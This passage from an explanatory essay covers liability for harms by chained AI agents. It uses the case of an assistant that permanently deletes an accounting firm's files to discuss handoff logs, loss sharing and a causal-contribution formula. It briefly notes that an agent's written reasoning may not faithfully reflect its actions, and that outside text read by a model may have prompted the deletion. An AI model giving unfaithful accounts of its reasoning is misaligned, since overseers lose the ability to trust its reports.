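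### Records of who did what

Any of these tests requires evidence of what happened. Srinivasan argued on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that lawmakers should require traceable records before accidents force courts to improvise. She was concerned with systems in which one company's agent chooses other companies' agents while it works. Suppose the accounting firm's assistant passes the clean-up to another company's file agent. If nobody recorded the handoff, the firm cannot show whether the assistant left out the word "test" or the file agent ignored it.

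Srinivasan proposes that each handoff record identify the agent that acted, the instructions it received, the output it produced and the company that built it. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify, because otherwise even a complete log might not be enough to trace an action to a company. Yao would add approvals, permissions and the state of the system to the record.

| Entry | Question it helps to answer |
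|---|---|
| The user's words and any outside text the model read | Did the user or a stranger ask for the deletion? |
| The model's version, its reply and the tool description it received | Did the model know that the deletion was permanent? |
| The token, its scope and the person who issued it | Had anyone granted this access for this task? |
| The approval screen, the answer and the time taken | Did a person make a real decision? |
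| The API's response and the time of final erasure | Could anyone still have restored the files? |

The agent's written reasoning belongs in the record too, but IMDA warns that it may not faithfully explain the agent's actions.

In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) write that organisations routinely use language models without a traceable record of how an output was produced or a named person who answers for it. Singapore's central bank is developing a system that would verify a financial AI agent's authority before a transaction and keep auditable records, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). Singapore's government has not committed to a national registry of agents.

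A company that expects to be sued has little reason to keep a complete log. Yao would let courts presume the worst when the company that controlled the logging has gaps in its records. Logs also hold sensitive material, in this case possibly the clients' tax details, so requiring companies to keep them creates another set of data that could leak. Recording which file an agent opened, but not the file's contents, would reduce that risk.

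The deeper objection is that even a perfect record doesn't settle how to divide responsibility. Crane and Railway agreed on the command and the kind of token but still disagreed about who was at fault. Srinivasan accepts that lawmakers also need rules for allocating liability and lists three options: making each company liable for the whole loss, dividing the loss by fault, or presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible.

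### When sharing the loss weakens the reason to act

Dividing a loss can leave every party with too little reason to prevent it. Suppose the developer, the integrator, the storage company and its customers each bear a quarter of the $2 million in the example above. The undo would prevent $1.9 million of losses, but the storage company would save only $475,000 of that, less than the $600,000 the undo costs, so it would not build it. The integrator would add its dialog, because its quarter of the $800,000 the dialog prevents is more than the $100,000 the dialog costs. Customers' losses would fall to $1.2 million, and the total cost, including the dialog, would be $1.3 million a year. If the storage company bore the whole loss and built the undo, the total would be $700,000.

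*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in safety testing. When one company tests how agents and tools behave together, that company pays for the test but everyone benefits. Without a legal requirement, each company therefore does best by spending nothing on testing.

They propose to set shares by causal contribution:

**contribution of a party = probability of the harm as events went − probability if that party's relevant decisions had been neutralised**

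A party's share is proportional to its contribution if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. In the accounting firm's case, the loss was certain given what the parties did. An undo feature would have cut the probability of loss to 5 per cent, so the storage company's contribution is 0.95. The integrator's is 0.40, and the developer's is 0.50 if better training would have halved the chance of the mistake. The firm's is 1.00 because a backup would certainly have saved the files. If these four parties bear the whole loss, the firm's share is about 35 per cent, the storage company's 33, the developer's 18 and the integrator's 14.

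The firm would therefore pay the most for omitting a backup, even though on these figures the backup would cost customers more than it saved them. The formula measures what each party could have changed but leaves out the cost of the change. Hu and colleagues also describe the contribution as a theoretical anchor that nobody can observe directly, so the companies' experts would dispute the numbers.

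A negligence rule deals with the weak incentive better, because it charges only those who omitted a precaution worth its cost. If the integrator has added its dialog and the developer has trained its model with reasonable care, the storage company is the only careless party and faces the whole remaining loss of $1.2 million. It is then worth spending $600,000 on an undo that prevents 95 per cent of that loss. This works only if the companies know in advance what counts as reasonable care, because otherwise each can hope that a court will blame the others.

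Until that standard is settled, Srinivasan's third option has the advantage of giving one company a clear reason to act. In the case of the accounting firm's single agent, the presumption would fall on the integrator, which could rebut it with its records. The integrator is not the cheapest cost avoider on these figures, but it chooses which storage services its product supports, so it could require a service to offer an undo function before connecting to it.
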